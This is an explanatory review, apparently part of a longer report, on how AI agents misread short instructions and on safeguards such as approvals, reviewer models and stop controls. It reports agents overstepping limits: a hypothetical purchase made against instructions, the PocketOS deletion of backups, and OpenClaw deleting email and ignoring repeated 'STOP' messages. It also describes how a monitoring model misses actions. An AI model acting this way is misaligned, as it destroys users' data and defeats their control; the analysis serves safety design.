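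Even CLARITI's questions were answerable only 37% of the time by this measure, about the same as GPT-5's. CLARITI asked three questions per bug, and roughly one got a useful answer. Users should be able to answer questions about which Sam they mean much more often, because they already know.

When the researchers removed the reward for answerability from CLARITI's training, its success rate dropped to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the text that the agent reads. That may be true, but this comparison is weak evidence for it, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. GPT-5 nano's questions were also answerable 34% of the time, yet they raised the success rate to 29.6%. Removing the reward probably changed CLARITI's questions in other ways too.

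### From simulated users to real ones

In all four projects, a language model that knew the full goal answered the questions. It always replied, no matter how many questions it got, and rarely had reason to misunderstand them. Li and colleagues say that their training assumes a cooperative and accurate user, and Huang and colleagues say that they haven't yet shown that their method works with real people.

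*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) makes the simulated users more difficult. Each has limited patience. Every question uses some of it, and a rejected proposal uses more. When too little patience is left for another question, the agent has to act on what it knows. The users may also change their minds without saying so, sometimes because a question made them reconsider.

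Questions still helped under these conditions. On retail customer-service tasks, the success rate was 49.9% for an agent that never asked and 71.6% with the best method. The gain was smaller on airline tasks (from 46.6% to 59.5%) and on a shopping website (from 52.5% to 58.0%). Zhang and colleagues think questions help more when the agent's actions change records, as a personal agent's usually do. Asking badly could be worse than not asking, since one published method scored 45.6% on the shopping website. No method tried on that website drew out half of the users' hidden requirements.

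Zhang and colleagues also examined 16,596 conversations from a working agent service. Among those on which two judges agreed, 23.7% had a mismatch between what the user wanted and what they had conveyed. All of these conversations had several turns, and misunderstandings can prolong a conversation, so the rate for single instructions may be lower.

Pranav and colleagues tested their trained questioner on 76 people. Each person described a photograph so that an AI system could recreate it, then answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. With the trained questioner, people answered an average of 2.81 questions, compared with 4.90 for the untrained version of the same model. They also finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and the resulting images were closer to the photographs.

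This is good evidence that training on simulated users can produce better questions for real ones. But the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. The whole exchange averaged 267 words, compared with 195. Typing 17 extra words on a phone takes 28 seconds at the average speed in Palin and colleagues' typing test, which could cancel out the time saved. The number of questions is a poor measure of the work they cause, because a model can ask fewer questions by putting more into each one.

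The conditions were also close to ideal. The researchers had offered a bonus for good results, and people could check the photograph for the answer whenever they wanted, whereas a user on her way to a train has to remember what is in her calendar.

The researchers had tried to prepare the model for impatience by training a second version on simulated users who stopped answering at unpredictable moments. In tests with such users, this version recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, less than the 69.1% recovered by the version trained on patient users. Real people also lost patience in a different way, answering fewer questions from the better questioner. Pranav and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough.

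People may also not realise that they are meant to answer the assistant's questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of studies at Google in which people discussed their own health problems with an AI assistant. In the first study, one version of the assistant gave an answer and then asked questions, and 9 of 10 people directly answered at least one. Another version only asked questions for the first few turns. All 10 answered it, and 8 preferred it.

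In the second study, the assistant wrote longer replies and put its questions sometimes at the end and sometimes in the middle. Only 1 of 10 people directly answered them. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and others didn't think the assistant needed a reply. One person said, "They're just questions for me to ask myself and to think about."

In the later studies, the researchers put the questions in a consistent place, and in one layout they moved the assistant's answer into a separate column. People began answering again. Sayres and colleagues credit both the layout and further training of the assistant, but their studies can't separate the two effects. The early groups were tiny, and the people in the second study had a wider range of health questions, but a drop from 9 or 10 out of 10 to 1 out of 10 is too large to ignore.

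An agent's report on a finished task can easily become this kind of long reply. If it ends with "Should I also offer Sam another time?", a user glancing at a phone may never see the question. The agent then gets no answer and can't tell whether the user missed the question, thought it was optional or is driving.

### When to ask

The best time to ask depends on what is missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the value of an answer changes during tasks that can take hundreds of steps. Answers about the goal lost nearly all their value once the agent had done 10% of the work. Agents that got these answers early succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of tasks, but after that point the rate fell back to the baseline. Answers about inputs, which for a report might include the file to use, stayed valuable until about halfway through.

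After the midpoint, asking any kind of question was worse than never asking. By then, the agent may have built so much on its own guess that a new answer leaves it with two incompatible plans. The timing was fairly similar across four models, which suggests it depends more on the task than on the model.

These percentages refer to how much of the work the agent has done, not to elapsed time. An agent that waits three hours for a reply is still at the same point in the task, but one that asks and keeps working may pass the point where an answer would help within a minute. So if the user is busy, the agent should put off the work that depends on her answer and continue with the rest.

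The following suggestions for errands on a phone combine these findings with common sense, and the experiments above did not test them:

- **Immediately:** An agent can search a calendar in a second or two and ask "Sam Ortiz or Sam Lee?" while the user still has the phone in her hand. This suits questions about the goal or the target, and it costs her less than a notification five minutes later.
- **At a natural break:** If the agent discovers a gap later, it can wait until she next opens the app or finishes a call. It needs some way to recognise a break, and permission to use that information.
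- **In a batch:** Minor questions, such as how to word an apology, can wait until the evening and arrive together. Each one has to remind her what it is about, because by then she may have forgotten. A batch is no use for anything with an earlier deadline.

### Questions for someone walking or driving

A question to a busy person should take as little effort as possible to answer, but a very easy answer may carry little information or be easy to give by mistake. Pranav and colleagues describe an existing system for design work that chooses among open, multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions because they take different amounts of effort to answer. The system also adapts when the user rejects a question. The table applies this idea to the message about Sam and gives design advice, not test results.

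| Form of question | Walking, with a phone | Driving, by voice |
|---|---|---|
| Open: "What should I cancel?" | The user has to type or dictate again, and may leave out the same details | She can keep her eyes on the road, but has to put a description together, and the software may mishear it |
| Options: "The call with Sam Ortiz, the lunch with Sam Lee, or neither?" | One tap, after a short look at the screen | Two names are easy to remember, but a long list isn't |
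| Yes or no: "Cancel the call with Sam Ortiz?" | One tap, which she may give without reading | The shortest answer, but she may say "yes" while half listening |

A short list of options is probably the best kind of clarifying question for someone who is walking. In the worked example, a list of four readings let the user identify the right one with a single tap, while a yes-or-no question can provide at most one bit of information. The list should include "none of these", in case the agent has misheard the name and every option is wrong.

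A driver shouldn't have to look at or tap a list. In a 2023 study by Monk and others, a voice-based driving mode required the least looking of several interfaces. Monk and colleagues cite that result in their 2026 paper on Gemini Live, but warn that voice systems may add to a driver's mental load, which can make hazards harder to notice. American road-safety guidelines limit how much a built-in screen may distract a driver, but the regulator hasn't set standards for voice systems. It is therefore often safest for an agent to wait until the driver has parked before asking a question.

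If the question can't wait, "Ortiz or Lee?" is better than "Do you mean Ortiz?" The answer is just as short, but she has to listen to the question to give it. Offering two names also guards against the accident with the Amazon Echo, which took a stray "right" from a conversation as confirmation, because "right" doesn't choose either name.

### Less checking after an answer

Even a good question with a quick answer can have a side effect. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a dinner. Half first answered two questions, each with two options, while the others got a recommendation straight away. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement the person had been given in writing.

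One requirement for the smart lock was that it be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it herself. A faulty recommendation would be a lock that fit her choice but took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
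| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. Some of their extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations they received matched the preferences they had just given, while the assistant picked at random for everyone else. The share of faults that people pointed out fell from 38% to 30%, which could be due to chance.

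Stronger evidence that questions create false confidence is that people who had answered them were less likely to point out a fault in a part of the plan that the assistant had asked about. Only 23% did so, compared with 37% when the fault was in a part it hadn't asked about. After answering a question about installation, people seem to have assumed that the assistant had dealt with installation.

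People in the experiment were checking requirements that the researchers had written, and they might check their own requirements more carefully. But unlike someone on the move, they sat at a screen that showed the requirements beside the recommendation and had to spend at least 20 seconds reading.

An agent could cause the same problem with the message about Sam. It asks which Sam the user means, she taps "Sam Ortiz", and it cancels the whole series. Answering the question correctly may make her less likely to notice the mistake. Zheng and colleagues argue that assistants should encourage people to keep checking after a question. One way, which they didn't test, would be to begin the agent's report with whatever it decided without asking.

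## Can approvals, undo and stop commands contain a misreading?

Approvals, undo and stop commands can contain some misreadings. Limits set in advance work without the user's attention, but they don't detect when an agent has picked the wrong meeting. Read-backs and approval requests can reveal a wrong choice, but only if the user reads or listens to them, and in a large test by Anthropic people let most dangerous commands through. Undoing a sent message doesn't help once somebody has read it, and at least one user tried to stop an agent by phone and failed.

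| Safeguard | When it acts | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Before the task starts | Decide in advance what the agent may do |
| Read-back | Before or during an action | Read or hear a sentence, and object if it is wrong |
| Approval | Just before an action | Judge the action and answer |
| Delay or draft | Between the decision and its effect | Look before the delay runs out, or send the draft later |
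| Undo | After the action | Notice the mistake while there is still time to reverse it |
| Stop | During the task | Notice that something is wrong and reach a control that works |

### Limits on what the agent may do

A limit blocks some actions regardless of what the agent thinks the user wants. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent, Codex, starts without network access, and the operating system usually confines it to the folder it is working in. If Codex misreads an instruction, it can damage files in that folder, but it has to ask before acting outside the folder or using the network.

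For everyday apps such as email and calendars, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels, though not every account or app offers all of them:

- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything.
- **Allow read actions:** it reads freely but asks before making changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** it also makes low-risk changes without asking.
- **Allow all actions:** it does anything the app supports without asking.

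OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending an email, deleting a record and making a purchase. Cancelling the call with Sam and writing to him could both qualify, so ChatGPT might still ask about them at the third level.

Limits work well against mistakes of scope. If the agent can change one meeting but not a series, it can't end the weekly calls, whether the user forgot to say "this week only" or her dictation software dropped it. But the same limit won't stop the agent from mistakenly cancelling the lunch with Sam Lee, because that also changes only one meeting. It also won't help if the software misses the word "don't".

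People can also easily misjudge how far a limit reaches. Before they turn on Dispatch, Anthropic tells them to check which files and accounts it can use, whether they trust every app involved, and how to cut off access quickly. It also tells them to consider everything the agent could do, not only what they intend it to do. Dispatch can click and type on the computer's screen, which bypasses the permissions that apply to files and connected services. If a user's mail program is open, the agent may therefore be able to send email even though she hasn't connected her email account.

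People also remove limits that get in their way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

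### Limits that travel with a purchase

Some limits apply to a single task. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer can't see the mistake, because the user gave the agent access to her account weeks ago and that access is still valid. Only the company that runs the agent has a record of her instruction not to buy.

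Luitel describes a system in which the limit would reach the retailer too:

1. The agent's provider keeps the user's original words and turns them into limits that software can check, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase".
2. The user sees these limits and approves them.
3. The provider signs them digitally, so that other companies can verify who issued them and whether anyone has altered them.
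4. At checkout, the retailer compares the purchase with the signed limits and blocks it if it breaks them.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, provides part of this. A user who is present approves the exact purchase. Otherwise, she can approve constraints in advance, and the agent can complete a purchase that meets them. The examples in AP2's overview include a budget and a list of permitted payment methods.

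Signed limits would protect a user whose agent forgets or ignores a clear instruction. They would do less against a misreading, because the provider's software would write the limits from its interpretation of her request. If it transcribes "thirteen" as "thirty", the signed budget is $30, and the retailer will check the purchase against the wrong figure. She can catch the error when she approves the limits, but she may be on her way to a train. The limits also won't include a requirement she never mentioned, such as a particular size, so the purchase won't be checked against it.

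An investigator could still use the records afterwards to compare her words with the limits and see whether the agent misread her or disobeyed her. AP2 doesn't settle who bears the loss in either case. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. But according to Luitel, it doesn't expressly require records that link the agent's provider, the retailer and the payment service.

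### Read-backs

A read-back can reveal almost any misreading, as long as it states what the agent decided. "OK, cancelling the thing with Sam tomorrow" only repeats the user's words. A better one would be "Cancelling tomorrow's three o'clock with Sam Ortiz, just this week. I won't message him." This gives the target and the scope, and shows the user that the agent doesn't plan to send an apology. An approval prompt wouldn't reveal that omission, because agents ask for approval only for actions they plan to take.

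Spoken replies may leave such details out. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave each of four AI assistants the same roughly 120-word account of an injury after a fight, 30 times in speech and 30 times in writing. The injury included a bump on the head, so they checked whether the assistant told the user to get medical care.

| Assistant | Median words, spoken reply | Median words, written reply | Advised medical care, spoken | Advised medical care, written |
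|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 76 | 217 | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Gemini | 44 | 404 | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT | 113 | 118 | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Grok | 42 | 388 | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

Three of the assistants gave much shorter replies in speech. GPT's spoken replies were about as long as its written ones but still left out the medical advice in 9 of 30 cases, so shorter replies can't fully explain the omissions. An assistant that leaves out such important advice could also fail to mention that it is cancelling a whole series. But the study used a single story and none of the assistants took any action, so its results are only a reason to test voice agents for unstated assumptions.

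Short replies do leave room for a read-back. The read-back about Sam Ortiz has 14 words, a third of the shortest median in the table. One of Claude's spoken replies included a read-back, retelling the user's story in a sentence and asking "Is that right?" Reading back ten assumptions is harder, because a listener can't skim a list or go back to the third item.

A small display could help with that. In *Souffleur*, Wolter, Benjamin and Elmqvist (2026) built a phone display for spoken conversations with an AI system. It shows a stack of short topic headings instead of a full transcript. Each heading has a line of at most six words on what the user has decided, such as "Room 4.12, still open". The current speaker's words appear at the bottom.

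In a test of the new display, 48 people each held one conversation of a few minutes on their own phone, on a topic such as a weekend trip. Half had the new display and half had an ordinary chat transcript. Partway through, a game of tic-tac-toe took over the screen for about a minute.

| | Transcript | Souffleur |
|---|---|---|
| How easy the conversation was to follow, out of 7 | 5.86 | 5.92 |
| Effort needed to keep up, out of 7 | 3.77 | 3.88 |
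| Median time to start speaking again after the game | 2.9 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Key points remembered afterwards | 27% | 22% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the study was too small to detect anything but large differences. People could look at the screen throughout and had nothing else to do, so the experiment didn't test whether they could follow the conversation in quick glances. It also didn't test whether they would notice a mistake on the display, which matters most for a read-back.

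There is some reason to keep the user's own words on the screen. An early user of Souffleur asked for a song whose Low German title the speech recogniser never got right, and the title reached her list correctly only because she corrected it aloud. After the game, six people with the transcript mentioned looking at the screen to find their place, compared with two of those with Souffleur. Wolter and colleagues conclude that a condensed display should still show the latest exchange in full. They also cite a driving-simulator study in which people rated a display of key words alone as more usable than two richer ones, so the best display for drivers may be sparser.

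A read-back takes less effort than an approval because the user only has to respond if something is wrong. But if she says nothing, the agent can't tell whether she agreed or wasn't listening. Silence therefore shouldn't count as permission to email Sam, and neither should a stray word, such as the "right" that the Amazon Echo picked out of background conversation.

### Approving one message, or all of them

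An approval prompt works only if it shows the mistake. "Send this to Sam Lee?" gives the user a good chance of catching the wrong Sam, while "Delete event 4471?" gives her almost no chance of catching the wrong event.

Some prompts also let the user approve future actions. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search, draft and send texts through Apple's Messages app on a Mac, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026). By default, the user approves each message and its recipients. According to iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026), she can choose "Allow once" for a single message or "Always allow sending to this chat" to skip future approvals in that conversation. OpenAI warns that the second option removes the final review before a message is sent.

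That standing approval is fairly narrow. If the user grants it for her chat with Sam Ortiz, ChatGPT still has to ask before it texts Sam Lee. This protects her against the wrong recipient, but ChatGPT could still send Sam Ortiz the wrong message, such as one saying that all their calls are off. The permission in the Muse keyboard sale was much broader, since it covered every Marketplace message. To withdraw approval for a chat, she has to remove it in ChatGPT's settings.

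Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, points out that only the person who installs the plugin approves its access, so the other people in her chats have no say. If ChatGPT misreads a request and quotes an old text to the wrong person, it may expose something a friend wrote in confidence.

OpenAI has a stricter check for purchases. *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, introduces ChatGPT Wallet, which some American subscribers can use to let their dots buy things. Before a dot pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the payment with her face or fingerprint. This review shows her most of the details the dot would get wrong if it misread her instruction. The scan confirms that the right person approved the purchase, but she may not have read the total.

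### What a 93% approval rate means

Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. It says so much clicking leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A 93% approval rate alone doesn't show that anyone was careless. Suppose an agent asks 1,000 times, and 70 of the actions are wrong. A careful user rejects those 70 and approves the other 93%. Another user reads nothing and taps "no" at random 7% of the time. She also approves about 93%, but that includes about 65 of the wrong actions. To tell these users apart, we need to know how often each approves wrong actions.

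Anthropic later measured this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic reports that only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and that the rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is much better evidence of approval fatigue than the 93% figure.

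The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts. Even so, real users would have to be several times more careful with their own files to catch most of the dangerous commands at these prompts.

It is less clear how the result applies to misread instructions. A misreading may be harder to spot, because "Cancel lunch with Sam Lee?" looks normal, whereas a dangerous command looks wrong to any programmer who reads it. But the user needs no technical knowledge to see that she didn't mean that lunch. None of the testers was walking or driving, as a user dictating an instruction might be. A user who gets three prompts a day may stay more alert than one who gets fifty in an afternoon.

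People seem to look harder at some prompts than others. In Anthropic's more recent data, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This may be because plans contain more to object to. But a plan also describes the work as a whole, so it is easier than a single command to compare with what the user wanted.

### A second model in place of the user

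Anthropic replaced most of the prompts with "auto mode", in which a second model checks the agent's riskier actions. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. OpenAI had already released a similar system for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate agent approves or denies actions that would take Codex outside its sandbox.

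In Anthropic's system, the agent can read files and edit those in the current project without a check. Most other actions go to the second model, which first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews that action more carefully. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

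Several of Anthropic's examples involve misreadings. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on a shared server, though she may have meant only those on her own computer. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. Anthropic says auto mode would block both actions because the users hadn't clearly authorised them. Another user asked for read-only access to billing, and auto mode caught Claude trying to use a role with full administrative control.

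"Cancel the thing with Sam" is much like "cancel my job". A reviewing model could detect that the user never said which Sam, and make the agent ask. But it doesn't have the results of the agent's searches, so it couldn't check whether the calendar has one Sam or two. It also gets the same text as the agent, so it wouldn't catch a misheard name.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw. An earlier test is more relevant here, because it used 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Auto mode missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but treated a loosely worded request as consent. For example, someone who says "Clean up the PR" is asking for a set of code changes to be tidied, but hasn't mentioned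 overwriting their history.

Auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. This low rate is probably its main benefit for a distracted user, since the few questions she still gets are more likely to deserve her attention. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Drafts and delays

A draft lets the user check for a wrong recipient or a wrong message when she has time. Nothing goes out until she sends it, so a missed notification does no immediate harm. But forgetting to send the draft is also a failure. If the apology to Sam Ortiz is still in her drafts folder at three o'clock tomorrow, he will be waiting for a call.

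A delay has the opposite weakness, because the message goes out unless she objects in time. A draft therefore suits a message that can wait, such as one offering another time next week, while a delay suits one that would do more harm late than slightly wrong, such as a note that she is running behind.

The results on plans suggest that an agent could show all the drafts it has held back in one list, with each action next to the words that prompted it: "You said 'the thing with Sam'. I've drafted a cancellation to Sam Ortiz, for this week only." People may read this list more carefully than a series of prompts because it is more like a plan, although nobody seems to have tested this with phone errands.

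Anthropic says Dispatch notifies the user when Claude needs her approval. Quoting her own words in that notification would also be useful.

### Where undo stops working

Undo is the only safeguard here that doesn't depend on anyone spotting the mistake in advance. The user can restore a calendar entry whether the agent misheard her, chose the wrong Sam or ignored a clear instruction. This is partly why auto mode lets Claude edit project files without review. Programmers keep a history of changes, so they can see what it did.

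Undo works while the effects stay inside systems the user controls. Once Sam Lee has read that lunch is off, the user can only write again to explain, and restoring the calendar entry may send him a second notification and confuse him further.

A disclosed address is worse, because a second message can't undo the disclosure. In the Muse keyboard sale, the seller could have deleted the chat and switched off the agent, and the buyer would still have known where he lived. The same is true of a medical detail or a photo. An agent should therefore treat disclosure as permanent and check it beforehand, even if the app makes messages easy to delete.

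Purchases can only sometimes be undone. Some shops accept returns, and ChatGPT Wallet preserves the card's usual protection in qualifying disputes. But in the shirt case, the companies could each produce accurate records and still disagree about whether the user had authorised the purchase.

Undo can also fail on files. Ji and colleagues note that in software operations, a single command with the wrong scope can drop a database with no clean way to restore it. Backups help only if the agent can't reach them, and in the PocketOS case the agent deleted the backups too.

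Undo only helps if the user notices the mistake in time. The agent should therefore report what it changed and how long the user has to reverse it, rather than just saying "Done."

### Stopping an agent from a phone

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email. The agent ran on a Mac mini, and she messaged it from her phone. According to a post quoted on Willison's blog (2026), she told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026).

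Her real inbox was far larger. A model can read only so much text at once, so a harness condenses the history of a long task when it gets too full, a step known as compaction. Yue says that the agent lost her instruction during compaction and began deleting emails. Her screenshot shows what she wrote next:

- **6:00 pm:** she asked what was going on.
- **6:01:** "Do not do that"
- **6:02:** "Stop don't do anything"
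- **6:03:** "STOP OPENCLAW"

The agent carried on. One of its commands was meant to bin every email older than 15 February except those on its keep list. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote, and she ran to the Mac mini to stop it there.

Goldman reports that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it tried to delete emails. Both rely on Yue's own account. The screenshot shows the commands but not how many emails she lost.

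The case shows that a limit stated only in a conversation can disappear from it. If the harness had let the agent read email but not delete it, losing the instruction would have done no harm. The case isn't evidence that short messages are dangerous. Her instruction was clear, and the agent had followed it for weeks, so a clarifying question wouldn't have helped. The messages telling it to stop were short, but "STOP OPENCLAW" was unambiguous.

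It also shows that a message saying "stop" isn't the same as a stop button. It isn't clear why her messages failed. The harness may have held them back until the agent finished what it was doing, or the model may have received them and carried on. A message works only if it reaches the model and the model then stops, while a proper stop control would make the harness end the task, however the model had interpreted its instructions. OpenClaw has since made the chat controls in its browser interface, including the one for stopping, clearer while work is in progress, but that wouldn't necessarily help somebody who gives instructions through a messaging app.

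A harness could handle this by halting the agent whenever "stop" arrives in any channel, including voice, before the model reads the message. The agent will sometimes stop when the user was speaking to her child, but a needless pause usually does little harm, and she can tell it to continue.

The user also has to know that something is going wrong. Yue saw the commands appear in her chat as the agent ran them. A user of Dispatch who sees only outcomes might have no reason to intervene until the work is finished. Dispatch needs the desktop computer to be awake with the Claude app open, so she could end a task by closing the app, but not from a train while the computer is at home.

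Stopping can leave a task half done. If the agent has removed the call from the calendar but hasn't yet written to Sam Ortiz, he will still expect her at three, and she will have no entry to remind her. So when an agent stops, it should tell the user what it has done and what it hasn't.
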